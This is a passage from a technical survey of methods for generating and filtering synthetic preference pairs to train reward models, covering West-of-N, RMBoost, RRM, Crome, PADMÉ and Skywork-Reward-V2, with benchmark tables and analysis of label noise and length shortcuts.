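| Plus West-of-N | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

When the pairs came from two samples per prompt, they made the reward model slightly worse on all three measures. Using the best and worst of 64 samples improved it instead. Pace and colleagues report that accuracy rose by up to about 2.3%, compared with the roughly 1% that earlier work found from doubling the human data. They conclude that the method helps about as much as adding a similar number of human labels. However, those extra human labels compared responses that mostly came from other models. Human labels on fresh samples from the model in training might have helped more.

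Some of the gain may come from the base model's design. A model that reads both responses together can be more accurate than one that scores them separately. The base model for TL;DR read them together and reached 72.5% accuracy, and the final reward model matched it despite having to score responses separately. West-of-N may therefore have transferred what the base model learned to the final model. This can't explain all of the gain, since Pace and colleagues also found gains, though smaller ones, with a base model that scored responses separately.

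A reward model can learn the base model's biases from these pairs, and a large N makes this easier. Suppose the base model's score is true quality plus 0.3 times length, where quality and length are unrelated and each is measured in standard deviations. With two samples, the chosen response is on average about 0.3 standard deviations longer than the rejected one. With 64, it is about 1.3 longer. The gap in quality grows in the same proportion, so the labels become more reliable, but length also predicts them better. Pace and colleagues saw no fall in performance up to 64 samples, but they didn't report how the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses compared.

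### Deciding the label before writing the response

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by deciding whether the second response should be better or worse than the first before the model writes it. The prompt for the second response includes the first one and a list of qualities, such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The model picks a few of these and changes the response accordingly. To make the blotting answer worse, it might leave out the cold water and add a false claim about salt.

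RMBoost resembles an older method called RLCD, which uses one prompt to request a good response and another to request a bad one. RLCD generates the two responses independently, so the "bad" one may turn out to be good. RMBoost instead generates a response by making an existing one better or worse.

The constructed label is wrong when the edit doesn't have its intended effect. Shen and colleagues had a language model compare the finished pairs, and it disagreed with the intended order in about 25% of them, compared with less than 5% for RLCD. They suggest the rate is lower for RLCD because its responses differ in only one respect at a time. This result counts against the method's main selling point, which is cleaner labels. But keeping the disputed pairs lowered accuracy by about a point or less on each of three datasets, so many of the disputed labels may have been right.

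Their theoretical argument has a related weakness. It uses a weight, β, which compares how often a labelled pair arises in the synthetic data with how often it would arise in clean human data:

β = [P(l) / P\*(l | x, y₁, y₂)] × [P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I) / P(y₂ | x)]

Here l is the label, x the prompt, y₁ and y₂ the responses, I the editing instruction, and P\* the probability that people would give that label. The closer β is to 1, the more training on the synthetic pairs resembles training on human ones. The ratio on the right measures how far editing moves the response away from what the model would ordinarily write. Shen and colleagues drop the ratio on the left, arguing that showing every pair in both orders makes its two probabilities equal. Showing both orders balances the labels overall, but it doesn't make people indifferent between two particular responses. The argument therefore assumes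 that the edits work, because when an edit fails, P\* is close to zero and β becomes huge, as it does when a judge mislabels a pair.

In the experiments, PaLM 2-L generated the synthetic data. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models, Gemini Nano-1 and Nano-2, after training on the original pairs alone or on a mixture. QA Feedback contains questions that a model answers from Wikipedia passages.

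| Training pairs | Nano-1, QA Feedback | Nano-1, UltraFeedback | Nano-1, TL;DR | Nano-2, QA Feedback | Nano-2, UltraFeedback | Nano-2, TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% | 67.6% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| Plus RLAIF | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 65.2% | 89.1% | 79.7% |
| Plus West-of-N | 60.9% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| Plus RLCD | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% | 66.8% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
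| Plus RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% | 68.4% | 94.1% | 82.8% |

RMBoost improved on the original data in all six comparisons, while RLAIF made the reward model worse in all six. A third model, PaLM 2-XXS, showed the same pattern. West-of-N did much worse here than in its own paper, lowering accuracy in six of the nine comparisons. Pace and colleagues found that its gains shrink when the base preference model is weak, which could explain the difference.

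Most of these gaps are small. Every accuracy for Nano-1 in this main comparison is a whole multiple of 1/256, which suggests that Shen and colleagues tested it on only 256 pairs, although the full test sets range from 1,272 to 83,629. If so, each QA Feedback figure has a standard error of about three points, and RMBoost's 4.3-point gain for Nano-1 comes from 11 pairs. The consistency of the results across datasets and models is better evidence than any single gap.

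Naming the qualities seems to matter. When Shen and colleagues asked only for a "good" or "bad" response, Nano-1's accuracy on QA Feedback fell to 63.7%, the same as with no synthetic data. For that dataset, the model also received a human-written reference answer. A team generating pairs for new prompts wouldn't have one, so its edits might be less reliable.

A reward model is most likely to learn shortcuts from features that editing tends to change along with quality, such as length. More complete answers are usually longer, and the chosen responses from both RMBoost and RLCD were generally longer than the rejected ones. If edits only made good responses worse, the reward model could also learn to detect edited text and reject it.

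### Bad answers from a stronger model

In generated pairs, the quality of a response often correlates with which model wrote it. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues described earlier, the larger model always supplied the chosen response. A reward model could fit such data by detecting the larger model's polish. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead took good responses from a weaker model and bad ones from a stronger model.

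It is hard to get a strong model to write a bad response that isn't obviously bad. The team first asked for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt so that it was slightly off topic. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the altered prompt as well as it could, and the older DeepSeek-V3 answered the original. The team paired both answers with the original prompt, marking the older model's as chosen and the stronger model's as rejected. For the wine question, the rejected response might be an excellent guide to removing wine from a carpet.

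The label is wrong if the altered prompt stays too close to the original. Advice on removing wine from a cotton tablecloth would also work for a cotton shirt, and if the stronger model explains it better, the response labeled as worse is the better one. The team checked the rewritten prompts by hand and with a judge model, and reported that their quality was high.

A reward model trained only on these pairs could learn to favour the weaker model's style, or to reward a response for mentioning a shirt regardless of what it recommends. Mixing in human-labelled pairs should limit both problems. The full training set had 82,000 pairs, including about 46,000 from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The largest reward model trained on it scored 95% on RewardBench. No published comparison removes the off-topic pairs, so their contribution is unknown.

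### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Pairing each prompt with responses to other prompts also discourages shortcuts, and it takes much less compute because no model has to write anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (robust reward model), observe that both responses in an ordinary preference pair are about the prompt, so a reward model can ignore the prompt and still do well. If the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, for example, counting words gives 80% accuracy. RRM adds pairs that a model can't get right without reading the prompt.

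For each original pair, a program picks two others at random and puts all six responses under the first prompt. Six responses make 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Simple rules label the other 14:

- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't, the one that belongs wins. There are eight pairs like this.
- If neither belongs, the label is a tie. There are six of these.

If the two other prompts ask how to hard-boil an egg and what the capital of Australia is, the program would produce pairs such as these for the wine question.

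| Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water. | Simmer the egg for ten minutes. | A wins |
| Wash the shirt hot. | Simmer the egg for ten minutes. | A wins |
| Simmer the egg for ten minutes. | Microwave the egg in its shell. | Tie |
| Microwave the egg in its shell. | The capital is Canberra. | Tie |

Suppose every originally chosen response has bold text and every rejected one is plain. A reward model that relied only on bold text would get every original pair right. Among the 15 pairs, five have a winner and differ in boldness. Bold wins three of them and plain wins two, so the same model would get 60% right. Four more pairs differ in boldness but are ties. Liu and colleagues state that this augmentation removes the influence of such features entirely, but here it only weakens the link between bold text and winning, because the original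 pair is still in the data.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, since any reasonable model will give an egg recipe a low score as an answer to a laundry question. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labelled 0.5. This filter favours pairs where a shortcut misled the model, so it should weaken the link further. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so about a third of the examined pairs passed the filter. Before augmentation, the chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs. Afterwards, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average.

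The table compares RRM with a standard reward model on RewardBench. Both started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The large gain on Chat Hard fits the theory, because that subset includes polished responses that miss the point of the question. The loss on Reasoning is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code suffer less from shortcuts. Another possible reason is that the new pairs mainly teach relevance, which doesn't help to choose between two solutions to the same problem.

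They then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses per prompt, and trained Gemma-2-9b-it on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% with the standard reward model to 52.5% with RRM. Without the length adjustment, it rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723, so the model mainly improved by reaching a similar win rate with much less text. ODIN, a method that trains separate scores for quality and length, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%. Leaving out the ties lowered RRM's length-adjusted win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the pairs in which relevance decided the winner.

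To test whether the reward models would learn a shortcut, Liu and colleagues also added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses and retrained both models. When some of the candidate responses contained the same phrase, the standard model was more likely than RRM to select those responses.

RRM's labels are wrong when an unrelated response is better than the rejected one, as in the second row of the wine table. The hot-wash advice may ruin the shirt, while the egg recipe does it no harm. The problem is more serious for dangerous prompts: if annotators rejected a response because it explained how to make a weapon, RRM still labels it as better than the egg recipe. Near-duplicate prompts also cause errors, because a good answer to one wine question is treated as irrelevant to another. The other responses should therefore come from prompts that are clearly different.

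### Editing one quality at a time

RRM's pairs differ in topic, so they can't teach a reward model to tell a correct answer from a nearly correct one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that combines unrelated prompts with RMBoost-style editing. Crome distinguishes causal attributes, which make an answer better or worse, from spurious ones, which only tend to accompany good answers. Accuracy is usually causal and length is usually spurious. A team only has to specify the causal attributes, which helps because nobody can list every spurious one in advance.

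Crome uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five causal attributes for each original pair. The model then rewrites the rejected response to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen response to make one worse at a time. Each rewrite forms a pair with the text it came from. Crome also places existing pairs, including the edited ones, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. The wine pair might produce the following.

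| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water. | Blot the stain and rinse it in hot water. | A wins (accuracy made worse) |
| Wine stain | Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water. | Rinse it in cold water. | A wins (completeness made worse) |
| Wine stain | Wash the shirt cold. | Wash the shirt hot. | A wins (accuracy improved) |
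| Boiling an egg | Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water. | Rinse it in cold water. | Tie |

The second and last rows show why Crome needs the ties. Making an answer less complete also makes it shorter, so the second row could teach a reward model to prefer length. The last row has the same two responses, but neither helps with boiling an egg, so a model that rewards only length will wrongly prefer the longer one.

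Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for pairs with a winner. For a tie between responses with a score difference of Δ, it adds:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 at a difference of 1 and 1.55 at a difference of 3. (The paper prints the combined formula with the opposite sign on this term, which would push the scores apart and is presumably a slip.)

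For each original pair, the edits produce about ten new pairs and the ties add about one more. Crome then applies the same filter as RRM, keeping a pair only if a baseline reward model's prediction is more than 0.2 away from the label. This drops a pair with a winner only if the baseline gives the right answer with at least 80% confidence. After this filter and some quality checks, the dataset is about 3.5 times its original size, including the original pairs, so just under a quarter of the generated pairs remain.

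The filter removes easy pairs but tends to keep mislabelled ones, since a competent baseline's preference will differ from a wrong label. Suppose Gemini's edit fails in 10% of the generated pairs, leaving them mislabelled, and the filter keeps 80% of those but only 17% of the correct ones. It would keep 23% overall, close to Crome's actual rate, and about a third of the remaining labels would be wrong. The true error rate is unknown. A team using this kind of filter should check labels after filtering, because a sample taken beforehand could contain far fewer errors than the data used to train the reward model.

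Srivastava and colleagues trained on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and compared Crome with a standard reward model and RRM. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B-IT as a pairwise model, which reads the two responses together, and as a Bradley-Terry model. The reWordBench column shows results on their own reconstruction of that benchmark of altered texts. The original was not public at the time.

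| Reward model | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairwise, standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 61.5% |
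| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 65.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 69.8% |

Crome's largest gains over RRM are on Safety, at 12.4 and 10.9 points. These figures are averages over three training runs, and results varied little between runs. RRM can label a harmful answer as better than an irrelevant one, whereas the model can learn from Crome's edits what makes an answer harmful. However, the Bradley-Terry version of Crome did worse than RRM on Chat Hard.

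On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, however, Crome's accuracy was about half a point below the standard model's. If UltraFeedback's labels partly reward length or formatting, a model that ignores those features should lose a little accuracy on that data. Crome may also have discarded something that matters. Formatting often counts as a shortcut, but Gemini listed format among the five causal attributes for a prompt that asked for a table.

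Crome's lead over RRM may also partly reflect the large amount of new text it adds from a strong model, since RRM only rearranges existing text. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the pairwise experiment with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT doing the editing, and Crome's lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal design matters more than the editor's knowledge, but the lead more than halved on both benchmarks, which suggests that the editor's knowledge matters a good deal too. A useful further test would use the same number of Gemini calls to collect ordinary judge labels.

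Ties mattered more for Crome than for RRM. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version with edits alone. Ties that used unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the rejected response in its original style to match the chosen one's quality, and labelling the two as a tie. Crome's theoretical guarantee doesn't explain why ties help, because it assumes that editing a causal attribute leaves all spurious ones unchanged. If that were true, the model wouldn't learn a preference for length from the edited pairs.

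The reward models also picked the best of up to 32 responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's picks to the standard model's in 45% of comparisons and the standard model's in 22%, and judged the rest ties. On a set of harmful prompts, 39.4% of Crome's picks complied with the request, compared with 42.1% for the standard model and 41.7% for RRM. With two candidates, all three figures were between 32% and 33%. Choosing from more candidates therefore made the selected responses less safe with all three reward models, though the compliance rate rose least with Crome.

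## Filtering the generated pairs

Every way of making pairs produces some wrong labels, and a filter should remove these without discarding too many good pairs. Teams usually run several filters in sequence. The order affects the cost, because later filters only process the pairs that earlier ones kept. If the filters' decisions are unrelated, the cheapest order ranks them by cost per rejected pair, lowest first. Suppose an entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, costs 0.02 cents per pair and rejects 10%, while a judge costs 0.3 cents per pair and rejects 25%. The entailment model should go first, because it costs 0.2 cents per rejection and the judge costs 1.2 cents. Simple rules that cost almost nothing should go before both, even if they remove only 1% of pairs.

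A team can set most of the filter thresholds using one human-checked sample. It draws about 300 generated pairs before any filtering and asks people to pick the better response in each pair without seeing the label. It then runs each filter on the sample and counts how many correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs the filter would remove.

The opposing pulls of right and wrong labels in the Bradley-Terry loss give a rough standard for reading these counts. If a share a of the labels in a group of similar pairs is right and the current margin is m, the average pull is:

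a(1 − σ(m)) − (1 − a)σ(m) = a − σ(m)

Training on a group of pairs with 40% correct labels moves the margin in the wrong direction if it starts at zero. A useful filter therefore removes labels that are much less accurate than the ones it keeps. If the removed and kept labels are about equally accurate, the filter only makes the dataset smaller.

### Format, duplicates and test overlap

Format rules catch mechanical failures, such as an empty response, an unfinished sentence, or a paraphrase that opens with "Here is the reworded version". In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and began by removing those where either response was "None". A rule against refusals needs an exception for dangerous prompts, where refusing may be the right answer.

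Length rules catch padding and lost content, but they miss a change in meaning such as "blot" becoming "rub". To set a limit, the team can sort the human-checked pairs by how much the length changed and find where the labels start to be wrong. It should also check how often the chosen response is the longer one before and after filtering, because a rule that removes mostly long rejected responses would teach the reward model to favour length.

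Liu and colleagues count a pair as a duplicate only if the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response all match. This finds exact repeats across datasets, but not pairs where the same two responses have their labels swapped. Such contradictions are worth looking for because either one label is wrong or the two responses are nearly tied.

Near-copies are harder to handle because augmentation makes them on purpose. The filter should remove versions of one seed pair only when they are too close to the original to add anything, but it can be stricter with matches between different seed pairs. The team has to set these cut-offs as it did for the seed set, by reading perhaps 50 matches at each of several similarity levels, because a random sample rarely contains two copies of the same pair.

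To remove overlap with test data, Liu and colleagues dropped every pair that shared a run of 13 words with an opening prompt in a benchmark. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. They later also searched the responses for runs of 5 to 13 words, had a language model review the matches, and found no further contamination.

A 13-word rule can't flag prompts with fewer than 13 words. "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" has 11, so the rule would miss it even if the test set contained the same question. Rules that match shorter runs can still miss paraphrases. Matching seed identifiers catches paraphrases of the team's own test pairs, and an embedding search can suggest others for someone to read. The threshold should favour removal, because a false alarm loses one training pair, while a miss can inflate the test score.

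### Whether the meaning survived

When a paraphrased pair keeps its original label, it needs a check that the rewording hasn't changed the advice. Embedding similarity is the check that takes less compute. It catches paraphrases that drift off topic or lose most of their content, but it can miss a one-word change to the advice. A change to either response can make the label wrong, so the pair's score should be the lower of the two responses' similarities to their originals. The invented counts below show how one could use a sample of 300 paraphrased pairs to set the cut-off.

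| Lower similarity in the pair | Pairs | Labels people agreed with |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.70 | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 70 | 52 (74%) |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 110 | 91 (83%) |
| Above 0.90 | 80 | 66 (83%) |

Accuracy stops rising at 0.80, so a stricter cut-off would discard pairs without improving accuracy. Whether to keep pairs between 0.70 and 0.80 depends on how easily the team can generate replacements. A cut-off may fit one sample well partly by luck, so the team should measure the final accuracy on a fresh sample of the pairs that pass the filter.

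Entailment is a stricter check. Testing whether the original entails the paraphrase catches added content, and testing the reverse catches omissions. For example, if "Blot the stain and rinse it in cold water" is paraphrased as "Blot the stain", the original still entails the paraphrase, so only the reverse test catches the missing rinsing step.

Requiring every sentence to pass can reject too many good pairs. Checking two responses of ten sentences each in both directions takes 40 checks. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, 55% of good pairs will fail at least one. The human-checked sample can show how many failures to allow. Language models may also report contradictions that aren't there. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on a similar labelling task. Where all nine were wrong, 51% of the confusions came from over-predicting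 contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

Neither check reliably catches a change of tone, as in the flippant reply about alcohol. The checks also don't suit new responses, which should differ from existing ones. For deliberately degraded responses, the entailment test works in reverse, because if each version still entails the other, the edit probably failed to make the answer worse.

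### Asking a judge to confirm the label

A judge compares the two responses without seeing the label, and the filter removes the pair if the judge's choice contradicts the label. This can catch failures that the earlier checks miss, such as a "bad" response that turned out well. The judge should see the responses in both orders, because some verdicts depend on position. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 20% of pairs regardless of content. With one random order, half of those verdicts match the label by chance, so 10% of all pairs pass without a real check. With both orders, one of the two verdicts always contradicts the label, so the filter removes all of these pairs. Running the second order only on pairs that passed the first gives the same result and costs less.

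*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) measured how much judges improve constructed labels. Its pairs are for testing evaluators of AI agents, not for training reward models. Each item in a pair is a trajectory, the full record of a customer-service agent's conversation and use of software tools. A language model writes instructions that steer the agent to perform badly, acceptably or well on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. Two runs of the same task under different instructions form a pair, and the label favours the run instructed to perform better.

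Two small language models then check each pair in turn, and either can reject it. Each model sees the pair's trajectories once, in random order. To test the filter, Chang and colleagues had two panels of three people judge 75 pairs each, then compared the constructed labels with the majority votes. Their percentages and the number of pairs at each stage give the following counts.

| Group | Pairs | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right (95% interval) |
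|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% (66–80%) |
| Removed by first judge | 36 | 14 | 22 | 38.9% |
| Left after first judge | 114 | 96 | 18 | 84.2% (76–90%) |
| Removed by second judge | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Left after both | 104 | 88 | 16 | 84.6% (76–90%) |

The first judge clearly helped, removing 55% of the wrong labels and only 13% of the right ones. The intervals before and after this step overlap slightly, but both are calculated from samples that include the 114 pairs that passed, so comparing the kept pairs with the removed ones is a better test. Labels were right in 84% of the kept pairs and 39% of the removed ones, a gap far too large to be chance.

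Of the ten pairs the second judge removed, eight had correct labels. The removed pairs were nearly as accurate as the ones it kept, so by the standard above it mostly made the dataset smaller. It raised agreement with one human panel by 2.3 points and lowered agreement with the other by 1.3. With so few removed pairs, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%, so a larger sample could still show that the second judge helps.

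The human majority can also be wrong. Any two annotators agreed 67.6% of the time on average, and all three agreed on only about half the pairs, so some of the 16 labels still counted as wrong may be right.

The benefit of filtering also depended on what the label measured. Filtering raised label accuracy from 90% to 93% for friendliness and from 62% to 81% for clarity, but only 52% of the clarity pairs passed the filter. A filter like this changes the mix of a dataset as well as its accuracy. Chang and colleagues partly restored the balance by regenerating rejected pairs up to twice, which brought the full dataset from 770 pairs to 1,000. The share that passed fell from 68% on the first attempt to 45% on the second and 36% on the third, so the retried tasks were harder. The labels on the 230 retried pairs may be less accurate, but the human panel saw only first attempts.

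### Why a second judge may add little

Language models tend to share mistakes, as TaP's judges probably did, so a second judge often misses the ones that the first let through. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this overlap by converting a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.39 for the nine judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

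*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, found much the same. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, two judges are worth 1.3 votes if they share a family and 1.5 if they don't. These tasks differ from preference judgements, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

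Another problem with the second judge in PADMÉ, gpt-oss-120b, is that it also wrote the steering instructions and played the agent in about a third of the pairs. It judged 114 pairs and rejected ten, none of them among the 42 in which it had played the agent, although seven of those 42 had wrong labels. If it had picked ten pairs at random, the chance of avoiding all 42 would have been less than 1%. Its own trajectories may have shown clearer contrasts, but a model is still a poor choice to check data it helped to make. A team with money for a second check could instead pay for a human vote on the doubtful pairs.

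### Human labels as a guide for machine filtering

In a two-stage project, Liu and colleagues used human labels to train and direct filters, which then sorted millions of pairs. Language models wrote prompts or responses in more than 99% of their 40 million pairs, so the project was largely a test of filtering synthetic data.

The first stage began with 80,000 pairs and used fewer than a million more. People verified some of the labels, using search engines and language models to check facts and code, but made the final decision themselves. At a reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, this comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human judgements. The team repeated the following steps eight times:

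1. Train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
2. For each human-verified pair, look for similar pairs in the unverified pool. Retrieve eight if the reward model got the pair wrong. If it got it right with probability p, retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs by majority vote, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

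A correct prediction at 60% confidence adds four new pairs, while one at 95% adds just one, so labelling concentrates on cases that are hard for the reward model.

The second stage filtered the rest of the pool without new human labels. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stayed if the gold model agreed with its original label and either the best model or a group of language-model judges agreed too. In all, 26 million pairs (65%) remained. In an experimental version, the team also flipped the labels of discarded pairs and returned those pairs to the dataset.

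Liu and colleagues compared several filters during the first stage, using an early version of the data. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score.

| Training data | Start | After 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Human guidance, with discarded pairs flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

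Human guidance added about five points after eight rounds, and flipping the labels that the filter judged wrong added another four. Without human guidance, flipping added almost nothing, as expected, since it helps only if the filter identifies wrong labels correctly. In another test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

More careful annotation also helped. Annotators' work raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with search and other tools.

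The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the flipped pairs raised the average to 88.6. Training on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, was enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model.

People also checked a sample of the second stage's decisions to keep or flip a label. The figures below show how often they agreed with the filter.

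| Filter | Kept labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone, and adding the best model to the gold model helped only a little. Training the filter on better labels made far more difference than adding another model.

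These agreement figures may overstate how well the method works. Annotators in the first stage followed criteria that a language model had drafted for each pair, and they started with pairs that had objective, uncontroversial answers. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The gold model therefore learned mostly from comparisons with a clear answer, and it may be less accurate on matters of taste.

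### Selecting by margin

Selection by reward margin should come last because it mainly chooses among sound pairs. Ranking pairs before removing the broken ones could put obvious failures near the top, such as pairs with an empty rejected response. A team could still calculate the margins early, since a reward model often takes less compute to run than a large judge.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs for DPO with a method called BeeS, which aims to give low priority to any pair with a low margin from even one reward source. One source is an existing reward model. The other is an implicit reward, computed from the change in a small language model's log-probabilities after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs. The two margins had little correlation across the datasets, so each could catch pairs that the other missed, but one or both could also be mostly noise.

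BeeS turns each margin into a probability p that the label is right and then combines them:

pᵢ = (mᵢ − L) / (U − L), with mᵢ first limited to the range from L to U

combined probability = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

The lower limit L is −2. BeeS sets the upper limit U so high that few pairs reach it, then keeps the pairs with the highest combined probability. If U is 6, three pairs might come out like this:

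| First margin | Second margin | p₁ | p₂ | Combined |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The pair with conflicting margins ranks last, as intended. But the pair with margins of 5.5 and 0.0 ranks first, even though the second source has no preference, because the formula gives great weight to probabilities near 1. Ranking pairs by the lower of their two probabilities would enforce the stated aim more strictly.

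Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on sets of 2,000 pairs, each chosen in a different way, and had GPT-4 judge its answers. The table gives the win rates, along with those from training on the full sets.

| Pairs used for DPO | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| High margin, reward model | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Near-zero margin, reward model | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
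| Most negative margin, reward model | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| High margin, implicit reward | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Near-zero margin, implicit reward | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Each single source did worse than random selection on one dataset, while BeeS did well on all three. On TL;DR, it did far better than either source alone. The full datasets are a less informative comparison because the model also trained for much longer on them, making two passes over 61,000 to 93,000 pairs. On TL;DR, even 2,000 random pairs beat the full set, which suggests that the long training was partly responsible for the full set's worse result.

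In all four experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, training on 6,000 pairs selected by BeeS, about a tenth of the data, beat training on the full set by 1.4 to 4.1 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 was again the judge, so it is uncertain whether human judges would find the same gains.

### Confident pairs or uncertain ones

BeeS favours pairs with large margins, whereas MARS makes the most copies of pairs with small margins, and Crome discards pairs that a baseline model already gets right with high confidence. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues for removing pairs whose rejected response has the higher reward, and *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues theoretically that large, consistent margins make DPO converge faster. In contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects difficult pairs and reports better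 results than a method that selects by margin.

Much of the conflict comes from using "margin" for two different measurements. A pair's label is probably right if a separate, trustworthy reward model gives it a large margin in favour of that label, whereas a large margin from the model in training means that model has little left to learn from the pair. The best pairs have reliable labels that the model in training hasn't yet learned.

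The pull formula, a − σ(m), quantifies this. The label accuracies below are invented, and the margins come from the model being trained.

| Pair | σ(m) | Label accuracy | Average pull |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Margin 0.1, machine label | 0.525 | 55% | 0.025 |
| Margin 0.1, human-checked label | 0.525 | 85% | 0.325 |
| Margin 3.0, machine label | 0.953 | 97% | 0.017 |
| Margin 3.0, human-checked label | 0.953 | 99% | 0.037 |

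Uncertain pairs are worth seeking out mainly when someone can label them well. Liu and colleagues follow this logic in two stages. They look for difficult pairs while people are supplying labels, and once the human labelling has ended, they keep the pairs that their reward models agree on.

The formula also helps explain why confident pairs suit DPO. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so its margin is zero for every pair. A pair whose label is 97% likely to be right then has a pull of 0.47, compared with 0.05 for a pair whose label is 55% likely to be right. Later, once the model has learned many of the clear pairs, difficult pairs with reliable labels become more useful.

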